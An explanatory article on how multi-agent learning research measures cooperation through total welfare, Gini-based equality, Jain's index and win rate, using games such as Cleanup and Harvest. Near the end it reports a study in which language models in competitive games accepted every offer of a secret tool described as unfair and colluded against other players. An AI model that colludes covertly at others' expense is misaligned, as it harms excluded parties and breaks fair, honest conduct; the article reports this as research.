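# Total welfare, equality and win rate as measures of cooperation among agents with mixed motives

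## Games with mixed motives and the three measures

Total welfare, equality and win rate are measures of how well a group of artificial agents cooperates. Total welfare is the sum of what all the agents earned, equality is how evenly those earnings were spread among them, and win rate is the share of games in which the group beat its opponent. Researchers use these measures in multi-agent learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn or act in a shared environment. When the agents' interests only partly overlap, the measures can give different answers about which of two groups cooperated better.

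### Agents, policies and payoffs

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. In this literature it is usually a neural network that learns by trial and error, and in recent work it is often a language model that reads a description of the scene and replies with its next move. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a mapping from the state of the environment to probabilities over actions. An agent that sees only part of the state has to choose based on what it observes.

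After each step the environment gives every agent a reward, a number that may be zero or negative. An episode is one run of the game from its starting position to its end, often 1,000 steps. An agent's payoff, or return, is the sum of its rewards over the episode. (During training most agents maximise a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less, but the payoffs that researchers report are normally plain sums.)

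An episode with N agents therefore yields N separate payoffs, R₁ to R_N, even when all the agents follow a single policy. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), a language model writes one program that all the agents run. The program takes the agent's number as an input, so it can send one agent to work and another to eat, and their payoffs can differ widely.

In a common-payoff game, every agent gets the same reward at every step, so the N entries in the list are identical and any one of them describes the outcome. According to Du and colleagues, choosing a measure for these games is easy, and researchers report the common reward or the win rate. Their review treats the two as equivalent, but shaped rewards, which give extra points for intermediate steps, can break that equivalence. In strictly competitive games, at the other extreme, the payoffs always sum to zero, so the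 total carries no information.

In a mixed-motive game, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests neither coincide nor fully oppose each other. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats common-payoff games as a special case of games with arbitrary payoffs. Measurement becomes a problem without the restriction to a shared payoff, because the game itself does not determine how to combine N agents' rewards into one number.

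### Social dilemmas

Most of the mixed-motive games in this literature are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by defecting even though all would do better if all cooperated. The classic case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the name and the prison sentences.

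Suppose two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both defect for this reason, each earns 1, when each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

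Du and colleagues give the general conditions for a two-player social dilemma. R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for the lone defector and S for the lone cooperator. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players are tempted to defect by greed (T > R), fear of being exploited (P > S) or, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both.

The condition 2R > T + S requires two cooperators to receive a higher total payoff than a defector and a victim do, 6 against 5 in the example. The usual definition for larger groups has no such condition. It requires that a cooperator receive more when everyone cooperates than a defector receives when everyone defects, and more than a cooperator receives when exploited. It also requires that greed or fear be present for some number of cooperators. These requirements do not guarantee that the total is highest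 when everyone cooperates. In one of the two standard test games, a group in which every agent spent all its time on the cooperative task would receive no reward.

### Cleanup, Harvest and StarCraft battles

That game is Cleanup. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues built it as a grid world, a simple video game on a board of squares, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). Agents earn 1 for each apple they eat. The apples grow in a field, but they grow more slowly as a separate body of water gradually fills with waste. Once the water is saturated (in the 2018 version, when waste covers 40 per cent of it), no apples appear. Each episode starts just past that point, so nobody can earn anything until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns nothing, and an agent cannot harvest while it cleans, as *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) points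 out. Each agent therefore does best by harvesting while others clean.

Harvest, also called Commons or Commons Harvest, comes from the commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). The chance that an apple grows back depends on how many apples remain within two squares of the spot. In the 2017 version, it is 10 per cent per step with more than four apples nearby, 5 per cent with three or four, 1 per cent with one or two, and zero with none. A patch that the agents strip completely therefore stays bare until the episode ends. The group does best if its members hold back, even though each agent does best in the short run by eating quickly.

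The rules of these games vary between papers, and some of the variations affect the measures. In the 2018 versions of both games, an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50. In the original commons game, a hit instead removes the target from play for 25 steps, without directly changing either agent's reward. Gallego's Cleanup has ten agents where the 2018 version had five, and subtracts 1 from an agent's reward each time it uses the cleaning beam. These deductions can make individual payoffs and the total negative, which causes problems for the equality index.

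Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which an agent must give up some of its own reward to provide what everyone shares. Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which each agent is tempted to deplete what everyone shares. The important difference for measurement is how the sacrifice is shared. All agents in Harvest can show restraint at the same time and to the same degree, but in Cleanup the efficient arrangement may be for a few agents to clean while the rest eat. In experiments by Hughes and colleagues, two agents did most of the cleaning in the successful groups of five. In a two-agent version, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) found the same division of labour in its starkest form among agents that learned independently, with one cleaning most of the waste and the other eating almost all the apples.

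Agents trained to care about the group can still end up with unequal shares. In *SocialJax*, a suite of fast versions of these games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) train the same algorithm either on each agent's own reward or on one reward that all the agents share. The shared reward changes what the agents try to achieve, but each apple still goes to the agent that eats it. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), four agents learned Cleanup from the collective reward, and one came to monopolise the apples while another mostly cleaned.

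Language models show a similar pattern. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put five different models into one extended game of Cleanup, each controlling one agent. Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning after two of the others had almost stopped. The mixed team gathered more apples than any team of five identical models except the team of five Claudes. But only the full list of payoffs shows that Claude earned far less than it had among its copies, and that the models that cleaned least gained most.

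Win rate comes from a different kind of game. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), each soldier or vehicle in one army is a separate agent that sees only its own surroundings, while the game's scripted AI commands the enemy. The battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat for the agents.

### The three measures

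Total welfare and equality are functions of the payoffs R₁ to R_N in a single episode. Win rate requires many episodes and does not use these payoffs.

- **Total welfare** = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N
- **Equality index** = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)
- **Win rate** = episodes won / episodes played

Some papers divide total welfare by the number of agents or by the length of the episode, which doesn't change the ranking as long as both are fixed. The fraction in the equality index is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from economics. It is the average gap between two agents' payoffs, divided by twice the mean payoff. The index is 1 when all payoffs are equal and 0.25 when one of four agents takes everything.

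The practice of reporting several measures dates from the 2017 paper on the commons game. A single learning agent has an obvious score, its expected return, but Perolat and colleagues argued that in a system with mixed incentives there is "no scalar metric that can adequately track the state of the system". They introduced four measures: efficiency, which is total welfare per step; equality, as defined above; sustainability, the average time at which agents collect their rewards; and peace, the average number of agents not removed from play by a hit.

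The training runs show why more than one measure is useful. At first the agents moved at random, and the apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 episodes they had learned to harvest so well that they destroyed the stock, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when acting at random. From about episode 1,500 efficiency and sustainability recovered, eventually to slightly above their starting level, while peace declined. The agents had learned to knock each other out of the game, which left fewer of them harvesting at any moment and gave the apples time to regrow. Efficiency alone would have shown the fall and recovery, but not that the recovery depended on conflict. In further experiments on maps with walled regions, inequality rose where an agent could easily keep others out.

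These formulas are still in use, and Gallego adopts all four. Earlier, in 2018, Hughes and colleagues modified the set. They kept efficiency, equality and sustainability, and for Cleanup they counted the waste that agents removed.

Win rate, which was not part of the 2017 set, comes from common-payoff team games. It entered work on mixed motives when researchers gave the members of a team separate rewards. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, using a StarCraft battle in which each unit earns rewards for the damage it does itself. They compare this to basketball, where a player's personal statistics and the team's victory often conflict. The paper reports total welfare and equality for Cleanup, Harvest and a two-player public goods game, and win rate for the battle, where its own method won 92.64 per cent of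 episodes. That win rate does not show how evenly the ten units shared the rewards or how large the rewards were.

### Three policies, three winners

A small example shows how far the measures can diverge. Four agents with separate payoffs face a common opponent, and a researcher compares three joint policies, A, B and C. The payoffs and win rates are made up, and each list gives the agents in the same order.

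| Policy | Payoffs | Total welfare | Equality index | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 1 | 60% |
| B | 30, 20, 10, 0 | 60 | 0.583 | 75% |
| C | 15, 15, 10, 10 | 50 | 0.9 | 90% |

Under B, the six pairs of agents differ by 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 10, for a total of 100. The formula counts every pair twice, once in each order, so the numerator is 200. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 60 = 480. The Gini coefficient is 200/480, or 0.417, and the equality index is 0.583. Under C, only four pairs differ, by 5 each, so the Gini coefficient is 40/400, or 0.1, and the equality index is 0.9.

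B is best by total welfare, A by equality and C by win rate. Total welfare ranks the policies B, C, A from best to worst, and equality ranks them in reverse, so every pair of policies is a case of rank reversal, in which two measures place the same two policies in opposite order. Win rate ranks them C, B, A, which matches total welfare in placing A last and equality in placing C above B.

Every agent earns at least as much under C as under A, two earn more, and the group wins more often, so A's only advantage is its more equal distribution. Choosing between B and C requires a trade-off, because B produces 10 more in total but leaves the fourth agent with nothing. A score that combined total and distribution would have to specify how much total welfare to give up for a more equal distribution.

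Trained systems also produce such gaps. In Gallego's experiments with Cleanup, an AI research agent tuned the process by which another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote policies for the ten agents. When the target was total welfare, the policies earned 3.20 per step with an equality index of 0.55. When the target was the payoff of the worst-off agent, they earned 3.16 with an index of 0.98, largely because the agents took turns cleaning. Total welfare alone would rank the first result slightly higher without showing that it was far less equal.

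## Total welfare: what the sum of payoffs measures

Total welfare is the sum of all agents' payoffs, regardless of who earned them. Researchers estimate it for a joint policy by averaging this sum over many episodes. It is also called the utilitarian metric, after utilitarianism, the ethical theory that ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing.

### The sum and its variants

Researchers use the total in at least four forms. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) uses the plain sum over all agents and time steps. Perolat and colleagues divide the sum by the length of the episode. They call the result an average over players, but their formula does not divide by the number of players. Du and colleagues describe a setting in which agents with separate, possibly private, rewards try to maximise the mean reward per agent. The fourth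 form is the total as a share of the best total any policy could achieve in the game.

All four rank policies alike when the setting is fixed and the best total is positive, but they may disagree when comparing different settings. In a made-up example, group P has four agents, and group Q has ten agents that play for longer on a richer map.

| | Group P | Group Q | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 4 | 10 | |
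| Steps | 1,000 | 2,000 | |
| Best achievable total | 50 | 100 | |
| Total | 40 | 60 | Q |
| Mean per agent | 10 | 6 | P |
| Total per step | 0.04 | 0.03 | P |
| Share of best total | 80% | 60% | P |

Q produces more, but P's agents each earn more and together make better use of what their map offers. The last row is probably the best measure of how well the groups cooperated, since a larger group on a richer map can produce more without cooperating any better.

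Dividing by steps can mislead when the policy affects how long an episode lasts. If a game stops as soon as the apples are gone, a group that collects 30 apples in 100 steps earns 0.3 per step, while a group that collects 100 apples in 1,000 steps earns 0.1. The commons game avoids this problem because its episodes have a fixed length.

The share of the best total is misleading when payoffs are negative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Altmann and colleagues use, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, so the totals are −2 and −4. Dividing each by the best total, −2, gives 1 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, so defection looks twice as good. A safer measure places each total on a scale from 0 for the worst possible total to 1 for the best, which gives 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection.

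Rescaling can also change a ranking when researchers average over several games, even if every policy plays all of them under the same conditions. Without rescaling, the game with the largest payoffs dominates the average. For example, two games might have best totals of 50 and 500. One policy earns 45 and 200, and another earns 20 and 250, so the second has the higher sum, 270 against 245. As percentages of the best totals, the first policy's results are 90 and 40 and the second's are 40 and 50, so the first has the higher average, 65 per cent against 45.

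The best total is rarely known in complicated games, so contest organisers have used substitutes. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition in which teams submitted agents for four mixed-motive games. The organisers rescaled each score using the worst and best results of existing baseline methods, so that a score above 1 meant beating the best baseline. Each game's weight therefore depends on the baselines. If the baselines perform almost equally in one game, a small difference in payoff there becomes a large difference in score.

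### Comparing one agent's payoff with another's

Treating the sum of payoffs as the group's welfare assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same to every agent. The sum can measure output without this assumption. In Cleanup and Harvest, for example, every apple pays 1, so the total is the number of apples collected minus any costs.

The agents' behaviour cannot show whether their rewards are in equal units. If a designer triples all of one agent's rewards, the policies that were best for that agent remain best, but the ranking of policies by total can reverse. In the earlier example with four agents, policy B led policy C by 60 to 50, although the fourth agent earned nothing under B and 10 under C. Tripling the fourth agent's rewards leaves B at 60 and raises C to 70, and any multiplier above 2 is enough to put C ahead.

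If policy A has a higher total than policy B but some agent does better under B, multiplying that agent's rewards by a large enough number will reverse the ranking. If no agent does better under B, no set of positive multipliers can reverse it, because each agent adds zero or a positive amount to the difference between the totals. The ranking is therefore independent of the units of each agent's rewards only when no agent is worse off under A.

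The same change can alter which outcome of a social dilemma has the highest total. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Doubling the first player's rewards leaves both players' incentives unchanged, since each still gains by defecting and still prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But mutual cooperation now yields 6 + 3 = 9, which is less than the 10 + 0 = 10 they get when the first player exploits the second.

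Rescaling all agents' rewards in the same way does not change the ranking by total welfare. Altmann and colleagues study changes in which every agent's reward r becomes cr + b, where c is positive and both c and b are the same for all agents. With N agents and T steps, a total W becomes cW + bNT.

The best-known defence of the sum is by the economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi assumed that each person evaluates risky prospects by expected utility, weighting the utility of each outcome by its probability, and that judgements about the good of society follow the same rule. He also assumed that if every individual is indifferent between two prospects, society is too. It follows that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The indifference assumption makes social welfare depend only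 on those utilities, and the expected-utility assumptions determine how. An even chance of two outcomes gives each person an expected utility halfway between the utilities of the two outcomes, so its social value must also be halfway between theirs. Only a weighted sum, plus a constant, always meets this condition.

The theorem does not determine the weights, however. Doubling all of one person's utility numbers and halving that person's weight leaves the social ranking unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until the units of utility are fixed. Harsanyi fixed them by imagining an impartial observer with an equal chance of being any member of society, with that member's tastes as well as circumstances. Such an observer would rank outcomes by average utility.

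The standard objection to summing payoffs, which Lionel Robbins pressed in the 1930s, is that nothing we can observe would justify the comparisons between people that a sum requires. A person's choices show how that person ranks the options, but not whether one person's gain is bigger than another's loss. Harsanyi replied that people make such comparisons all the time, based on how similar they are to each other. That reply has little force for trained agents, because a programmer chooses the units of their rewards. But the programmer can also stipulate that the units are equal, and readers can see that assumption and dispute it.

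A common proposal is to rescale each agent's utility so that its worst possible outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1. The weight given to each agent's gains then depends on outcomes that may never occur. If a designer adds a jackpot that one agent could win but never does, that agent's best possible outcome improves, and all its actual gains count for less.

The problem is more serious when agents have different roles. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest in which language-model agents haggled over fruit, organised strikes and agreed on which pub to visit. A wage and an evening in a favourite pub have no natural common unit. The organisers also randomised the settings of each scenario, and considered the raw scores "incomparable between agents as well as between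 scenarios".

### Which rewards count

Many training methods alter the agents' rewards, so a researcher who reports a total has to choose which rewards to add up. The experiments by Altmann and colleagues involve three versions. The environment produces the original reward, and an outside function changes it as training proceeds to imitate effects such as worn sensors or shifting demand. The agents then adjust the changed rewards by exchanging incentives, and they learn from the result.

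For Harvest, total welfare and equality are calculated from the environment's original rewards. This is sensible because the outside changes to the rewards can alter measured welfare even when behaviour stays the same. One change multiplies rewards by 1 + 0.001m, where m is the training epoch. By the end of training, at epoch 4,000, the multiplier is 5, so agents whose behaviour had not changed would appear to have quintupled their welfare. Another multiplies rewards by e^(−0.001m), which falls to about 0.018 over the same period and would make a stable group appear to collapse.

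Adding up the agents' adjusted rewards would cause a different problem. In DRIVE, the incentive method the paper introduces, an agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the sender's reward. The sender adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. Suppose a defector earns 5 while exploiting a cooperator who earns 0 and has averaged 0. The cooperator replies with −5, so the defector's reward falls to 0, the cooperator's rises to 5, and the total stays at 5.

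With more than two agents, the adjustments need not cancel. If the same defector exploits two neighbours who each receive 0, each neighbour's reward rises to 5, but the defector's is reduced only once, because the rule applies only the most negative reply. Rewards of 5, 0 and 0 become 0, 5 and 5, so the total doubles although the agents have produced nothing more. The adjusted rewards are useful for training because they make defection unattractive, but their total would be a misleading measure of welfare.

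The main experiments avoid the question by measuring behaviour instead of payoffs. The measures are how often both players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, how often agents collect coins of their own colour in a coin game, and how late in the episode agents collect apples in Harvest. Changing the reward scale does not affect these measures, but a reader has to assume that the behaviour they describe is good for the group.

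Even original rewards reflect the designer's choices. This version of Harvest deducts 0.01 from every agent at every step, which lowers the total by 30 in each episode with 12 agents and 250 steps. The deduction is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect a ranking within the experiment, but the totals cannot be compared with those from versions of Harvest without it.

### Whose payoffs count

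So far the sum has covered every agent in the game, but contests that place agents among unfamiliar ones usually score only some of the players. In the 2023 Melting Pot contest, each test scenario combined "focal" agents submitted by a team with "background" agents built by the organisers, which the team had never seen. In some scenarios the focal agents were the majority, and in others they were visitors to an established group.

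In the contest Trivedi and colleagues describe, a team's score in a scenario was the mean payoff of its focal agents, and the organisers averaged the rescaled scores over scenarios and games. The final round had 51 new scenarios with 80 episodes each, and 8 of 23 teams beat the best baseline. The organisers also defined social welfare as the sum of payoffs over all players, focal and background, choosing the plain sum "for simplicity" over alternatives such as Nash welfare. This sum did not enter the score and affected only the choice of scenarios, which the organisers restricted to those where an agent could achieve its goals while also promoting social welfare.

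That restriction guarantees that agents can do well by cooperating, but it doesn't rule out a strategy that earns more by harming others. Suppose two focal agents and one background agent can earn 10 each by sharing. If the focal agents instead take everything they can, they earn 14 each and the background agent earns nothing. Total welfare falls from 30 to 28, but the team's score rises from 10 to 14. Any policy that raises the focal agents' payoffs raises the score, however much the background agents lose.

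Several of the contest's best teams did something like this. The organisers found that teams with high focal payoffs often left the background agents with low ones, especially teams that had programmed their agents by hand. In Territory, a game in which players claim walls and can eliminate each other, videos showed two focal agents eliminating the only background agent and then dividing the territory between them.

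The first-placed team, whose agents were entirely hand-coded, described how its agents recognised one another. At the start of Territory they all performed a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots, and they treated any neighbour that didn't as an outsider. In the contest's version of Cleanup, they lined up along a wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners while the rest only ate. The cleaners could also switch to eating once they had seen two or three other players in the water, leaving the cleaning to those players. The agents did cooperate, but much of that cooperation was among copies of the same program.

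The organisers wanted agents that others could not easily exploit, and scoring the sum over all players instead could reward exploitable ones. In the example above, the total would be highest if the focal agents earned nothing and let the background agent take 40. The organisers concluded that several welfare measures would have discouraged antisocial play better, and they suggested reporting the background agents' mean payoff as a second measure. That seems right, since the two measures together would distinguish agents that do well alongside others from agents that do well at others' expense.

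Many of the same organisers ran the Concordia contest the following year, and the question of whose payoffs to count arose again. Smith and colleagues first describe an ideal protocol that scores the proportion of all agents in a scenario, both focal and background, that play jointly cooperative strategies. They chose this measure partly to avoid comparing one person's welfare with another's. The measure works only where the designers already know which behaviour is cooperative, and they built their scenarios with this requirement in mind.

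The contest departed from the ideal. The organisers ranked the 25 teams' agents mainly by Elo, a chess rating system based on head-to-head comparisons, in which the size of a win doesn't matter. They also reported scores rescaled to each scenario's theoretical minimum and maximum, on which the average agent reached 0.426. Three other ranking methods produced the same top three, so the result did not depend on how the organisers combined the scores. But all four methods rank the submitted agents, so we can't infer from their agreement whether the winners' partners also did well.

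### Whether a high total shows cooperation

Researchers often treat a high total as evidence that agents have learned to cooperate. This inference depends on at least three premises: that the agents would have earned less if they had not cooperated, that nothing except cooperation raised the total, and that the total is highest when cooperation is greatest. The 2017 commons study by Perolat and colleagues used agents that are simple by present standards, but its results are relevant to all three premises.

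The first premise did not hold at the start of training. The total was already close to its highest value, but only because agents moving almost at random were too clumsy to deplete the apples. An idle agent in Harvest can also raise the group's total, because it does not deplete the apples either. A high total is therefore informative only when compared with a baseline, and untrained agents, the natural baseline, can be surprisingly hard to beat.

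The total later recovered, but its recovery depended on conflict, which counts against the second premise. When the researchers disabled the knock-out action in a control experiment, the agents ended up harvesting much less sustainably.

Another experiment showed how exclusion can take the place of cooperation. Only one of twelve agents could knock others out. It learned to guard a small part of the map, where it kept the apples growing and earned more than the others, which generally stripped the rest of the map. The researchers had already found that an agent alone on a map learns to harvest sustainably, because it bears all the losses from overharvesting. The guard put itself in the same position by keeping the others away by force. Its careful harvesting added to the total payoff, but it was tending what had become private property rather than cooperating.

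On the walled maps, where every agent could knock others out, the first agent to learn to defend a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. On one map with an especially rich region, the other agents never caught up.

For the third premise, the researchers compared groups with different numbers of "taggers", agents whose policies used the knock-out action. Late in training, a tagger always earned more than a non-tagger, whatever the others did, so the stable outcome was for everyone to tag. But the average payoff was highest in a mixed group with seven non-taggers, higher than when everyone tagged or when no one did. The group with the highest total was therefore not the most peaceful one.

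A high total is still useful evidence in games where nobody can exclude anyone and selfish agents reliably do badly, because it is hard to explain there without some form of cooperation. In other games, researchers need to look at what the agents did as well as what they earned.

Frequent cooperation does not always produce a high total either. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) simulates 10,000 players on a grid who play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours and tend to imitate those with higher payoffs. Besides plain cooperators and defectors, the population includes punishers and rewarders, who also cooperate. A punisher gives up ε of its own payoff to reduce a defector's payoff by δ, and a rewarder gives up ε to raise a cooperative partner's payoff by δ.

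Rewarding adds δ − ε to the total, which is a gain whenever the recipient gains more than the rewarder gives up. Punishing always subtracts ε + δ, because both sides lose. Punishment can raise the total only by preventing defection.

The losses can be large. With the simulation's payoffs, which match those of the earlier example, mutual cooperation yields a total of 6 and mutual defection yields 2. A defector and an ordinary cooperator together get 5, while a defector and a punisher get 5 − ε − δ. That total falls to −1 when ε and δ are both 3, the highest values the authors examine. Suppose that half the players are punishers, half are defectors, and pairs form at random. A quarter of the pairs are two punishers, half are mixed, and a quarter are two defectors, so the average total per pair is (¼ × 6) + (½ × −1) + (¼ × 2) = 1.5. A population of only defectors would average 2, so the group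 is worse off when half its players cooperate than when none do.

This calculation covers a single round, and such a mixture might not last. In the simulations, cooperation was most common where punishers gave up little payoff and punishment had a strong effect, and defectors survived under every policy tested. Within those limits, punishers did most to sustain cooperation but produced what Nguyen and colleagues call a "negative-sum outcome", while rewarders did less for cooperation and more for welfare. The welfare results appear as colour maps without stated values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

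Their model also includes an outside institution that can pay or fine players at its own expense, and their definition of welfare subtracts the institution's spending from the players' total. Without that subtraction, every subsidy would count as new welfare, even though the institution had only moved the money.

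## Equality of payoffs: the Gini coefficient and its faults

Total welfare stays the same when one agent's loss equals another's gain, so it does not measure how a group divides its payoffs. Most researchers use the Gini coefficient for this, or the equality index, which is one minus the coefficient. Corrado Gini proposed the coefficient in 1912 to describe incomes and wealth.

### The average gap between two agents

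Suppose we draw two agents at random, with replacement. The expected gap between their payoffs is the sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all ordered pairs, divided by N². Dividing this gap by the mean payoff removes the unit of reward, and halving the result keeps it below 1 as long as no payoff is negative. Since the mean is the total payoff divided by N, the denominator becomes 2N times the total, as in the formula given earlier.

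Policy B in the three-policy example paid 30, 20, 10 and 0. The average gap is 12.5 and the mean payoff is 15, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.417, the same as before.

There is a quicker way to get the same number. Sort the payoffs from lowest to highest and call the k-th one x_k. In the comparisons with other agents, x_k is the larger payoff k − 1 times and the smaller one N − k times, so its net weight is 2k − N − 1:

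Gini = Σ (2k − N − 1) x_k / (N × total)

For policy B the weights are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the coefficient is (0 − 10 + 20 + 90) / (4 × 60) = 0.417. Because the weights depend only on rank, moving one unit from B's richest agent to its poorest lowers the coefficient by 6/240, and moving one unit from any agent to the next poorer one lowers it by 2/240, however far apart their payoffs are.

The sorted formula also gives the coefficient's maximum. No weight exceeds N − 1, so if no payoff is negative, the numerator is at most (N − 1) times the total and the coefficient is at most (N − 1)/N. It reaches this value when one agent takes everything. The maximum is 0.5 for two agents, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. An equality index of 0.5 therefore means that one agent takes everything in a pair, but in a group of ten it could mean that five agents share everything equally.

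Some researchers remove this dependence on group size. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) divides by N − 1 where the usual formula divides by N, so equality is 0 when one agent receives everything, whatever the size of the group. For two agents, this doubles the Gini coefficient. The paper reports an equality of 0.06 for a pair of agents trained on their average reward in Cleanup, which would be 0.53 under the usual formula. Comparing the 0.06 directly with figures from papers that use the usual formula would badly overstate the difference in equality.

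The usual Gini coefficient stays the same if an identical second group joins the first. Payoffs of 0 and 10 give 0.5, and so do payoffs of 0, 0, 10 and 10. With N − 1 in the denominator, the same two lists give 1 and 0.67. Both versions are valid and useful, but a paper has to state which one it uses.

### Jain's index

Rajendra Jain, Dah-Ming Chiu and William Hawe proposed another measure in 1984, for the sharing of resources in computer systems:

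Jain's index = (Σ Rᵢ)² / (N Σ Rᵢ²)

Like the equality index, Jain's index runs from 1/N to 1 when no payoff is negative. If k of the N agents share everything equally and the rest get nothing, both indices equal k/N. They differ in other cases because Jain's index squares the payoffs, which makes it more sensitive to a single very high payoff.

| Payoffs | Gini | Equality index | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|
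| 30, 20, 10, 0 (policy B) | 0.417 | 0.583 | 0.643 |
| 15, 15, 10, 10 (policy C) | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.962 |
| 40, 20, 20, 20 | 0.150 | 0.850 | 0.893 |
| 33, 33, 17, 17 | 0.160 | 0.840 | 0.907 |

The last two rows have the same total, but the two indices rank them in opposite order for equality. This also happens in published results. For Harvest, *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* reports a Gini coefficient of 0.093 for its own method and 0.101 for a rival, PCGrad, but a Jain's index of 0.959 for its own method and 0.965 for PCGrad. The differences are tiny, so the two methods were probably about equally fair.

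### Negative payoffs and totals near zero

Everything so far assumes that no payoff is negative. In many versions of these games, deductions can make payoffs negative, and the coefficient then stops working. In the table below, the two agents' payoffs always differ by 10.

| Payoffs | Total | Gini | Equality index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6, −4 | 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 5.1, −4.9 | 0.2 | 25 | −24 |
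| 5, −5 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| 4, −6 | −2 | −2.5 | 3.5 |

If the gap between payoffs stays the same while the total approaches zero, the coefficient grows without limit. When the total is negative, the coefficient is negative too, so the equality index is above 1, and a wider gap at the same total raises it further.

This problem occurs in published results. In their paper on gradient adjustment, Woojun Kim and Katia Sycara tested two agents in a coin-collecting game where each agent loses 2 whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. For agents that learned only from their own rewards, they report a Gini coefficient of 0.509 and a Jain's index of 0.498. Both values are impossible for two agents without a negative payoff. With payoffs a and b and a positive total, the Gini coefficient is |a − b| / 2(a + b), which exceeds 0.5 only if a or b is negative. Jain's index is ½ + ab/(a²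 + b²), which falls below 0.5 only if a and b have opposite signs. At least one run must therefore have left an agent with a negative payoff. The values are only slightly outside the normal range, and the outcome was clearly very unequal. But they are averages over four runs, and one run with a total near zero can dominate such an average.

The risk of negative returns is greatest early in training. In the 2026 paper that divides by N − 1, every method earned negative returns in Cleanup at first, because untrained agents kept firing the punishment beam. Equality values plotted for those first episodes would have been meaningless.

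Even a deduction that is the same for everyone can distort the comparison. In Altmann and colleagues' version of Harvest, each agent loses a fixed 2.5 per episode. This lowers the mean without changing the gaps between agents, so it can change a ranking by equality but not one by total welfare. Suppose two agents earn 4 and 6 under one policy and 15 and 25 under another. The Gini coefficients are 0.1 and 0.125, so the first policy is more equal. After the deduction, they are 0.2 and 0.143, so the second policy is more equal. Reporting the average gap in units of reward, without dividing by the mean, avoids both problems, but the result can be compared only between games with the same reward scale.

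Another solution is to add up payoffs over a longer period. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) did this in a study of cheating, *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. Four small language models played 20 short games of a text version of Cleanup, and 50 games of Liar's Bar, a card game in which players bluff and challenge each other's claims. Partway through, the researchers offered a player a secret tool to share with one partner, either a private message channel or a supply of private hints. The offer described the tool as unfair to the others. In separate tests of 500 offers for each tool, all four models accepted every time.

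Liar's Bar deducts points for some events, and the excluded players in Cleanup earned almost nothing, so the index could have been unreliable for a single game. Zeng and Rudzicz therefore computed it from each player's score over the whole series.

| Equality index | No tool | Private channel | Private hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar | 0.741 | 0.595 | 0.694 |
| Cleanup | 0.937 | 0.670 | 0.786 |

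Equality fell in both games, but for different reasons. In Liar's Bar the channel raised the allies' mean score per game from 10.33 to 31.80, while the other two players stayed at about 3. In Cleanup the allies' mean fell from 6.79 to 5.87 and the other players' from 5.54 to 0.32. The group's total therefore rose about 2.6-fold in Liar's Bar and halved in Cleanup. A fall in the equality index alone does not distinguish gains by the allies from losses by the other players.

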